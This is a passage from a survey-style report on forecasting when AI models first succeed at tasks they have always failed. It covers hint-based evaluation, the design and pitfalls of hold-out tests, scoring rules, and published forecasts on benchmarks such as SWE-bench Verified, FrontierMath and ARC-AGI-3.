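Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, used this kind of help to compare raw language models, those not yet post-trained. They ran six as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and five solved none. After post-training, models from those five families solve between 39% and 81%. Most of the raw models could not reliably operate the tools an agent needs, so their zero scores were very weak evidence of how well they could do after post-training.

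To get past this obstacle, Yu and colleagues recorded successful runs by stronger agents and reran each task's tests after every change to the code. They found the first change that made the tests pass and had the raw model continue from just before that change. With 32 attempts per task, the share of tasks solved ranked ten models in almost the same order as their scores after post-training, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had a correlation of −0.39 with their post-training scores.

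This result ranks models but does not forecast their scores or the point at which they first succeed. The raw models started very close to the end, after a stronger agent had found the bug and done most of the work. A tester could start them progressively earlier and treat the share of the run already completed as a hint level, but Yu and colleagues did not try this. The steps of a long task may differ too much in difficulty for equal increases in that share to give equal amounts of help.

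Even with help, a model can score zero for reasons unrelated to its ability. One model in Yu and colleagues' tests scored zero because its server was overloaded and returned empty answers, which the scoring software recorded as failures. It scored 34.7% on a clean rerun.

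## Hold-out tests: checking forecasts against stronger models

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from hold-out tests, which are quick because nobody has to wait for new models. But researchers choose the models, tasks and error measure after the results exist, and each choice can make a method look better at predicting first success than it is.

### Building the test

Researchers first divide the models into a weaker and a stronger group. They then fit every part of the method to the weaker group alone, including the steps that prepare the data. Ruan and colleagues, for example, used only the weaker models to calculate the principal components and fill in missing benchmark scores. Finally, researchers predict the stronger models' scores and measure the errors.

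The choice of cut decides what the test can show. Take six invented models from developers A, B and C, all tested on one task:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2023 | 10^22 | 0% |
| A2 | 2023 | 10^24 | 12% |
| B1 | 2024 | 10^23 | 1% |
| B2 | 2025 | 10^25 | 45% |
| C1 | 2025 | 10^22 | 8% |
| C2 | 2025 | 10^24 | 40% |

Researchers could divide them in at least four ways:

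| Models used for the fit | Fitted | Held out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute up to 10^23 | A1, B1, C1 | A2, B2, C2 | How do scores change with more compute? |
| Released before 2025 | A1, A2, B1 | B2, C1, C2 | What could someone have forecast at the end of 2024? |
| Score of 1% or less | A1, B1 | A2, B2, C1, C2 | Can models near the floor predict models above it? |
| Developers A and B | A1, A2, B1, B2 | C1, C2 | Does the curve work for a new developer? |

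With the cut by release date, a sigmoid fitted to B1 and A2 forecasts 65% for B2, which scored 45%, and 0.07% for C1, which scored 8%. A forecaster at the end of 2024 would therefore have missed C1's success, the first by such a small model. The cut by compute hides this mistake because it includes C1 in the fit. It even uses a 2025 model to predict A2, which came out in 2023.

Splitting the models by score comes closest to the problem of predicting first success, but it biases the fitted curve downward. A model that truly succeeds 2% of the time has a 40% chance of scoring 1% or less on 100 questions. If it does, it joins the weaker group with a score below its true success rate.

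An expanding-window test repeats the cut by date. In the example, researchers would fit the 2023 models and predict 2024, then fit both years and predict 2025. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting methods this way on 38 models, divided by release date into four groups, which gave three rounds of prediction. The extra rounds add less evidence about first success than they seem to, because the success rate on a task first rises above zero only once. In earlier rounds the correct forecast is still zero, and in later ones the rise has already begun.

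Leaving a whole family or developer out of the fit tests whether a relationship holds for models built differently. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this with 34 models from ten developers, predicting each developer's scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from its scores on a software benchmark. The fit can include models stronger than the ones it predicts, so passing this test doesn't show that a curve extends to stronger models.

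### How a test can flatter a method

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, show how much a predictor's measured accuracy depends on how the data are split. They collected 56,143 results on BIG-Bench from 51 models and trained predictors on them. With a random split, the best predictors explained 95% of the variation in the held-out scores. But a random split can put a model's results with one and three worked examples in the training set and its result with two in the test set, so the predictor only has to interpolate between them.

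When Ye and colleagues held out every result from the largest PaLM model, the share of variance their predictor explained fell to 15%. When they used a tenth of that model's results to choose the predictor's settings, but not to train it, the share rose to 57%. Training on that tenth instead raised it to 68%. Access to a small fraction of the held-out model's results can therefore turn a failed forecast into a moderately good one.

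Leaks can also occur while researchers prepare the data. If they calculate principal components from all the models, the held-out models help define the scale used to predict them. The target benchmark can leak as well, so Pimpale and colleagues left it out when they calculated the components. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, recalculates its summary of benchmark scores for each split of the models. But it chooses the best of several prediction methods by their errors on the held-out models, and warns that this makes its reported errors too optimistic.

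Researchers also get overly optimistic results when they choose a formula after seeing which one fits the held-out models. Suppose they try 20 useless formulas, each with a 10% chance of landing close to the held-out scores by luck. If the formulas' errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will land close. The researchers can avoid this by choosing the formula with a second hold-out test inside the weaker group, or by settling on one before they collect new results.

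*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a method that failed such a check. Howe studied small networks that begin to generalise long after memorising their training data. One signal inside the networks seemed to give 34,200 training steps of warning. On fresh runs, under rules fixed in advance, the signal raised false alarms, and it turned out to detect mostly the experimenter's changes to the training.

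Random splits cause a different problem when models are derived from one another. Public leaderboards contain many fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so a random split puts close relatives on both sides. A predictor can then do well by recognising the base model. Ye and colleagues found that their predictions were most accurate when the fit included a similar task or model family. To test a forecast for a truly new model, researchers also have to remove its relatives from the data used for fitting.

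Hold-out tests can mislead if training data contain the test questions. A weak model that has memorised some answers will have early "successes", which make it look easier to forecast when success rates start to rise. A sound forecast will look too low if only the stronger, held-out model has memorised the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found in their 2024 study of multiple-choice scoring that one model family, INCITE, was a slight outlier, and suspected that its training data contained benchmark questions.

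When a forecast's error is smaller than the noise in the held-out score, the close match can be luck. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. A forecast within half a point of the final checkpoint's score might have missed by more than a point if training had stopped slightly earlier.

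Heineman and colleagues also used a ladder of smaller models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. The forecast errors tended to be larger on noisier tasks (correlation 0.65). Four tasks had similar errors of 2% to 3% but different amounts of noise, and the researchers trusted the errors more on the less noisy tasks. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints improved the forecasts.

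Their measure of noise, the standard deviation divided by the average score, works poorly when scores are near zero. If every checkpoint scores zero on a benchmark, no noise is visible and the measure becomes zero divided by zero.

### Tasks chosen because a model later solved them

Researchers test lift-off forecasts on tasks that a stronger model has already solved, because measuring a forecast's error requires knowing where lift-off happened. Snell and colleagues used four benchmarks on which larger open models had risen above chance, and Ruan and colleagues used tasks already known as emergent.

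Other researchers discard tasks on which every model scored zero. Ye and colleagues removed all such BIG-Bench subtasks, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* justifies leaving out such cases on the grounds that prediction is then trivial. But it is trivial only for someone who knows that the largest model also failed. A forecaster who has only the small models' results sees the same zeros whether the largest model will succeed or fail.

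Such a selection can make a useless method look good. Suppose that every existing model fails 100 tasks, and that the next model will solve ten of them. A forecaster says "lift-off" or "still zero" for each:

| Forecast | Solved by the next model | Stayed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-off | 8 | 72 |
| Still zero | 2 | 18 |

This method forecast lift-off for 80 tasks and "still zero" for 20. The next model solved 10% of each group (8 and 2 tasks), so the forecasts did not help predict which tasks it would solve. A hold-out test that includes only the solved tasks still gives the method a success rate of 80%, because it had forecast lift-off for 8 of those 10.

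A better method might also catch eight of the ten lift-offs but raise only 9 false alarms instead of 72. The next model would then solve 47% of the tasks that the method predicted would lift off and 2% of the others. The two methods have identical results on the solved tasks, so a researcher needs the tasks that stayed at zero to tell them apart.

Ye and colleagues found several false alarms, in which their predictor forecast a jump that never came, and they describe overestimation as a common mistake. They found these cases among the predictions with the lowest R², the share of variation explained. Overestimates lower R² very sharply when the true scores barely change, so these examples don't show how often false alarms happen.

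Howe looked for an early warning that a model would learn to continue a repeated sequence. The candidate was a simpler attention pattern, in which the model attends to the previous token. In ordinary runs, this pattern formed before the ability did. To measure false alarms directly, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability, some because their training text contained no repetition and others because they had only one layer, which is too few.

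The warning worked on the original artificial language, with no false alarms in ten blocked runs. Howe then designed a language in which looking back one token was useful for another reason. The pattern formed in every model trained on this language, and the rule raised false alarms in all ten blocked runs. A stricter rule, which also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour at the same checkpoint, raised none.

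Howe reports that suitable rules raised no false alarms across 33 blocked runs, though the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is still about 9%. In earlier experiments on arithmetic, no rule kept the false-alarm rate to 5%, because blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before they succeeded. All these forecasts concern when a small model will gain an ability during its own training, and the language-model experiments covered only one ability. These results do not show how often forecasts for larger models raise false alarms.

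Failures also occur without deliberate blocking, as in the smallest Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied. A hold-out test could include such runs, as long as the forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

Researchers could make a fairer test from a public benchmark by listing every task that models still always failed on a chosen date and forecasting all of them. In early May 2026, that list would have included all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A researcher who later tested a method only on the task that GPT-5.5 solved would learn whether the method could predict a success, but not how many of the other 199 tasks it would also have predicted would soon be solved.

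Models may later succeed at a task on which all models so far have scored zero, so the task's label is provisional. Howe therefore separates runs that would have succeeded with more training from runs that never could have. Forecasters can avoid the ambiguity by stating a limit, such as "no model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP will solve this task".

### Why average error misleads

Suppose 20 models come out one after another. The first 19 score zero on a benchmark and the twentieth scores 5%. A forecaster who always predicts zero misses the first nonzero score, but is right 19 times out of 20, with an average error of 0.25 percentage points. Another forecaster predicts zero for the first 18 models and 5% for the last two. This forecaster expects the first nonzero score one model too early, and is also wrong once by 5 points, so the average error is the same.

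Dividing the error by the true score, as Heineman and colleagues do, doesn't help. If a model scores 0.5%, forecasts of 0% and 1% both have a relative error of 100%, although only the second predicts any success. If the true score is zero, the relative error is undefined or infinite. R² is also undefined when every true score is zero, because the scores don't vary.

### Measures that fit first success

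For tasks that have lifted off, researchers can measure the error in the forecast lift-off point, and compute is a convenient unit for it. If lift-off happens at 10^24 FLOP, forecasts of 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 are both off by a factor of two, but the second is more dangerous because it predicts lift-off too late. Averaging the errors without regard to direction would hide this difference.

Tasks that all models still fail can also test forecasts. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP still fail a task, a forecast that models would first succeed at 10^24 FLOP was at least ten times too low. A forecast of 10^27 FLOP remains untested, so researchers should record it as unresolved rather than correct.

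They should also count missed lift-offs and false alarms separately, and record how much warning each correct forecast gave. In Howe's main experiment, the attention pattern and the training loss were equally good for predicting the order in which 30 runs would gain the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both. The correlations don't show that the attention pattern gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training, while the loss gave 50 steps.

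A stated probability gives more information than a yes or no. Forecasts are *calibrated* if tasks given a 10% chance of lift-off lift off about 10% of the time. One way to score forecasts is the Brier score. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a lift-off and 0 otherwise.

In the example with 100 tasks and ten lift-offs, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.10, and one who says 10% for every task scores 0.09. The 10% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to watch. If the better method assigned probabilities of 47% and 2.4%, it would score 0.062, because it would be calibrated and also separate the more likely tasks from the less likely ones. A stricter alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone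 who put 0% on a task that a model then solved.

Checking calibration takes many tasks. Suppose a forecaster gives a stronger model a 10% chance of succeeding at each of 20 tasks, and it fails them all. That is not very surprising, because it would happen 12% of the time even if the probability were right and the tasks were independent. Models often start succeeding at tasks from the same benchmark together, so 100 such tasks may provide far less evidence than 100 unrelated ones.

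### How far the main studies extrapolated

| Study | Cut | Distance extrapolated | Fitted models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Model size | About 2.5 times the compute | Often below 1% |
| Snell and colleagues | Model size and training stage | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | At or very near the floor before fine-tuning |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7 times | At least 5 points above chance |
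| Ye and colleagues | Largest PaLM held out | 9 times the parameters of the next PaLM | Any, but no tasks with only zeros |
| Owen | Compute | 10 times, for the main result | Already rising on aggregate scores |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Model size | About 80 and 200 times the compute | 27% to 39% on MMLU (floor 25%) |
| Ruan and colleagues | Compute, or score for agent tasks | Up to about 450 times, more on arithmetic | 2% to 18% for a Llama 2 model at the cut |
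| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | Compute or model size | 1,000 times or more on Delphi | Near the floor without hints |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date | The next quarter of the models | Any |

These distances are not directly comparable, because Ruan and colleagues' forecasts use the stronger model's own scores on easy benchmarks, and the long forecasts in *Hinted Scaling Laws* rely on worked solutions or a capable teacher. Among the studies that used neither kind of help and fitted their forecasts to models that scored near the floor, the longest forecast reached about four times the compute.

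### What the public record allows

Better measures can't make up for missing data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the evidence. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Costa looked for systems with both a published estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A system's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

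Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. The gaps depend on which companies publish their compute and which systems METR tests, so the seven are not a random sample, and a curve fitted to them may not hold for the rest.

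Much of the evidence also comes from METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in the programme could affect many of them. In a hold-out test within this data, the forecast could closely match the result even if both contain the same error.

Changes to a benchmark can create or hide a trend. Costa compared seven systems measured on both the original and revised versions of METR's time-horizon test. When the time horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If a hold-out test fits a forecast to scores from the old version and checks it against scores from the new one, part of the apparent progress will come from the change of test. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in how the two versions scale would take about 31 systems tested on both.

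The audit's percentages describe a selected sample, not all AI systems, and developers have private data that might fill some gaps. Costa recommends that forecasters publish the exact test version, prompts, tools and computing budget, and choose their hold-out test in advance. But with only seven systems, fitting a curve of time horizon against compute to the four weakest would leave only three to check it against.

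## Forecasts published before the result was known

Publishing a forecast in advance avoids the hindsight that can make hold-out test results look better than they should. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in advance, and Marin did the same with its loss forecasts. But the formulas need a model that already exists, and loss is easier to predict than a benchmark score. Other forecasters have tried to predict when models not yet trained would reach particular benchmark scores.

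### Three agent benchmarks, a year ahead

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (professional-level hacking puzzles) and RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning research problems).

They first compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score from its release date or training compute, which are known in advance. Two fit a sigmoid directly to the date or compute. The other four use a straight line to predict the model's general ability from its date or compute, then a sigmoid to turn that ability into a score. Ability was measured by either the first principal component of the model's scores on other benchmarks or its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. To predict the best models instead of average ones, they fitted the straight line only to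 models that no earlier model or model trained with less compute had beaten.

They tested the six routes on the 38 leaderboard models described earlier. For the leading models in each period, the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, were:

| Measure of ability | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

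The forecasts used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then score from Elo, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating. Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, and many models lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. The hold-out test gave the forecasts only limited support because it used no agent benchmarks and some of its test periods lasted just two months.

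Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple agent, which they ran with 17 models, and for the best publicly known agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results, which involved little elicitation, so they made a single forecast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2024 and 2025:

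| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agent | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with OpenAI's o3) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the agent's starting code and 1 is a human expert baseline. Models already scored above zero on all three benchmarks when the forecasts were published, so the forecasts tested how well forecasters could extend a curve that had already begun to rise.

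The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench score was 0.40 above the forecast, although it covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date and near the early end of the interval.

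The forecasters had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted. Almost all the AI models in their data had improved mainly through more pretraining, but OpenAI's o1 had just shown that reasoning training could help models make much better use of computing power when answering. They also suspected that METR's light elicitation made the RE-Bench forecast too low. Both explanations fit the forecast errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the one on SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose more slowly than predicted.

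The forecast dates also depended heavily on elicitation. The central date for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026 with the best agents and January 2028 with ordinary ones. A forecast of first success therefore needs to specify the agent.

If every model had scored zero on one of these benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues could still have predicted the next models' Elo ratings, but not their scores on that benchmark.

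### Dating a first success on a common scale

Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability, the benchmark's difficulty and a parameter that sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-5's estimated ability was 2.65, and the ability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

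Two models that both score zero on a hard benchmark can have very different values of C, because they score differently on easier benchmarks. The forecaster can therefore extend the trend in C even when scores on the hard benchmark show no trend. To estimate when the first success will occur, the forecaster calculates the value of C at which the expected score reaches one solved task, then uses the trend to estimate when models will reach that value.

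Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and α is 4. One solved task is a score of 0.5%, which has a logit of −5.3, so C must come within 5.3/4, or about 1.3, of the difficulty D. Starting from 2.65 and gaining 0.55 a year, the wait depends on D:

| Difficulty D | Expected score now | Wait for one expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.06% | 11 months |
| 5.0 | 0.008% | 22 months |
| 5.5 | 0.001% | 33 months |

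Today's best model would score zero in about 88% of runs even on the easiest of these benchmarks. The zeros rule out low values of D but are consistent with all three values in the table. The wait also depends on the slope, α. If D is 4.5, lowering α from 4 to 3 cuts the wait from 11 months to 2.

The forecaster therefore has to estimate difficulty from something other than scores of zero. Ho and colleagues report a milder form of this problem. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, and they think the fit probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. A forecaster who used those estimates would expect the first success too late. If all the scores were zero, their method's penalty on large values would largely determine the estimated difficulty, D.

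Human working time could provide an independent estimate of a task's difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to individual tasks, giving each a difficulty b, and compared b with the time that people with relevant expertise need for 170 tasks collected by METR. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. On this scale, the best models' time horizon doubled about every six months.

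BRIDGE uses models' results to estimate how long a task would take a person. For a task that every model fails, a forecaster would instead have to estimate the difficulty from the human time. Suppose experts need 40 hours for such a task, and the best model's time horizon is 5 hours and doubles every six months. The horizon would reach 40 hours in 18 months, when a model should succeed half the time. The first success should come sooner. If the task's slope is 2, a model has a 5% chance of success once its ability is about 1.5 units below the difficulty. That corresponds to a horizon of 12 hours, which models would reach in about eight months.

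Individual tasks can fall far from the line. The forecast date would move a year earlier if models found the 40-hour task as hard as a typical 10-hour one, and a year later if they found it as hard as a typical 160-hour one. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates would be unreliable. In METR's results, they count a task as solved only if the model succeeds in at least half its attempts, which hides early successes.

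The trend in ability can also change. Ho and colleagues report that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated ability over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They chose that date as the worst case. Looking back over all their data, they found that the yearly gain in ability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 around April 2024. In the example above, with D at 4.5 and α at 4, the wait would be 18 months at the slower rate and 9 months at the faster rate.

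A single number for general ability also misses specialised strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. One unusually specialised model can therefore succeed at a task before the date forecast for first success. Ho and colleagues mention that their trend could be used to forecast individual benchmarks, but the dated forecast they highlight is for a value of about 4.4 on the ability scale itself by October 2028.

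### Forecasts by people

From late 2024, AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. The median forecasts were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Their errors were similar to those of Pimpale and colleagues' curves on the first two benchmarks and much smaller on RE-Bench.

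Of the tests in this survey, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came closest to one that models almost always fail. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 while people were still answering. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 had already beaten the median forecast made before its announcement, a year ahead of the deadline. The overall median forecast was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after o3, so the accurate overall median came mostly from people who had seen the score rise sharply.

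Epoch AI gives two likely reasons why the Cybench forecasts were too low. Many forecasters did not extrapolate the existing trend, and some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Epoch AI has no firm explanation for why the SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high. Scores had room to rise, since faulty tasks probably account for only 5% to 10% of the benchmark and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's own runs. Forecasters had also reasoned soundly that developers were training hard for this benchmark and that scores were at the stage where they rise fastest.

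*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, also overestimated progress on this benchmark. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities it tracked moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Time horizons on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected forecast curve, but they appeared to fall short because a mistake in the published graph made the ratio 0.66.

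By the autumn of 2026, most other forecasts looked too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025, he forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after that survey closed, though the problems change over time.

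Todd gives two causes for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The logit scale supports this, since the three steps measure 0.71, 0.20 and 0.81 respectively. The mistake is even easier to make closer to zero, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is about as large a step as one from 2% to 4%, but no ordinary benchmark would detect it.

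AI models had already had some success on all these benchmarks before Todd made his forecasts. Forecasts of when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, are a better test of predicting first success. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though nobody had yet formally validated the result. A single event isn't enough to show that 7% was unreasonable, but he considers it a bad miss. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

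The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, which is close to asking when a model will first cross a danger threshold. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast for weapons mainly to doubts that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Three related events are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, and the outcome depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as on its models.

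### Stated chances of specific first successes

In January 2026, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence about tasks that she was fairly sure no AI could yet do. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20%. In August, she scored them in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

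| Area | About 80% likely | August | About 20% likely | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
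| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Mathematical Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of the year. By mid-August, two were clearly done, and the visual novel and the mathematics paper arguably were too. She estimated that progress was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

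Several results were hard to judge. AI agents had proved new theorems, but some readers doubted that agents could explain the proofs well enough to write the paper unaided. Cotra thought an agent might be able to organise a birthday party if somebody spent enough on the software around it, which nobody had a reason to do. One project's agents had won 6 of 10 games of *Slay the Spire* at the easiest level, but they used tools built specially for the game, and the forecast required general-purpose tools.

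These forecasts predicted first success, with probabilities and a deadline, and did reasonably well. But they rest on one person's judgement, so another forecaster can't apply the same method to a new task the way they could with a fitted curve.

Cotra extrapolated the trends that she could measure. The longest software time horizon was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that she raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend continued. By early March, she considered 24 hours clearly too low.

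### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3

Cotra based her FrontierMath forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' common scale. She expected the index to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, which implied a score of about 85% on the easier Tiers 1–3. She lowered that to about 80% because progress usually slows near the top. For Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, she predicted the score the index implied but gave no number.

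Models passed her forecast for the easier tiers by September. That month, GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The index probably implied a score below 85% for Tier 4, which is harder than the other tiers, so this forecast was also too low. It was not a forecast of first success, because the best Tier 4 score was already 18.8% in December 2025, according to the play-money prediction market Manifold (2025).

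Leading models started much closer to zero on ARC-AGI-3, scoring under 1% when ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March. The benchmark consists of 135 game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules (ARC Prize, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's verified scores, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

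No published forecast appears to have used a fitted curve to predict when this rise would happen, but traders on Manifold bet on it. In the spring of 2026, traders in *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance at 15% before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. The 52% forecast correctly favored a model reaching that score before January 2027, though only 26 people had traded. Around May, traders in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance that a model would match the human baseline that year at 16%, and one trader put it below 1%.

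The scoring makes a sudden rise more likely. Traders noted that it includes a quadratic penalty for extra actions. If the score on each level is the baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, squared, a model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%, and one that needs 20% more scores 69%. A model could therefore finish many levels and still score close to zero. One trader completed a game in 469 actions, against a baseline of 577, but scored 76.6% because he used more actions than the baseline on a couple of levels.

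ARC Prize also changed the scoring in April. It replaced the second-best human result on each level with the median one, and allowed scores of up to 115% on a level so that a poor score on one level would matter less. It estimated that this would add about half a percentage point to scores. That is a small change to a score of 70%, but it increases any score below 1% by more than half.

Better tools could have an even larger effect. A commenter on another Manifold market pointed to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the public games with fairly simple added software, when official scores were very low. The public games may be easier than the hidden ones, so the two results are not directly comparable. But GPT-6.2 Astra's verified results also varied with the set-up. It scored 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than with the standard one. Traders betting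 on whether a model would match the human baseline therefore also had to guess which set-up would count.

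## Prediction intervals when the data are mostly zeros

Most published forecasts give a single score or date. A prediction interval gives a range, such as the span of almost eight years in which Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench. If a forecaster publishes many 95% intervals, about 95% of them should contain the result. Such intervals are hardest to construct for a task that every model has failed, because the usual methods estimate uncertainty from the scatter in past results, and there is no scatter when every result is zero.

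A forecast of a larger model's success rate can be wrong for four reasons. The testers may have made too few attempts, so a model that succeeds 1% of the time may score zero. The fitted curve's parameters, such as its slope, may be uncertain because few results constrain them. The curve may have the wrong shape, for example because the trend breaks sharply beyond the observed data. And the developer may train the next model in a new way, so the old curve no longer applies. Most interval methods account for only one or two of these errors.

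### The upper bound after 200 failures

The 95% upper bound on a model's success probability after n failures has a convenient approximation:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. For 200 failures, it gives an upper bound of 1.5%, and the exact bound is 1.49%. A model with a success probability above the exact bound would succeed at least once in more than 95% of tests with 200 attempts.

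This bound can be calculated without fitting a curve, but it covers only the error from making too few attempts. It also depends on how the testers divide those attempts among tasks. If they made ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 1.5% applies to the average across the tasks. The model could still have a 26% chance of solving one of them, since at that rate all ten attempts would fail about 5% of the time.

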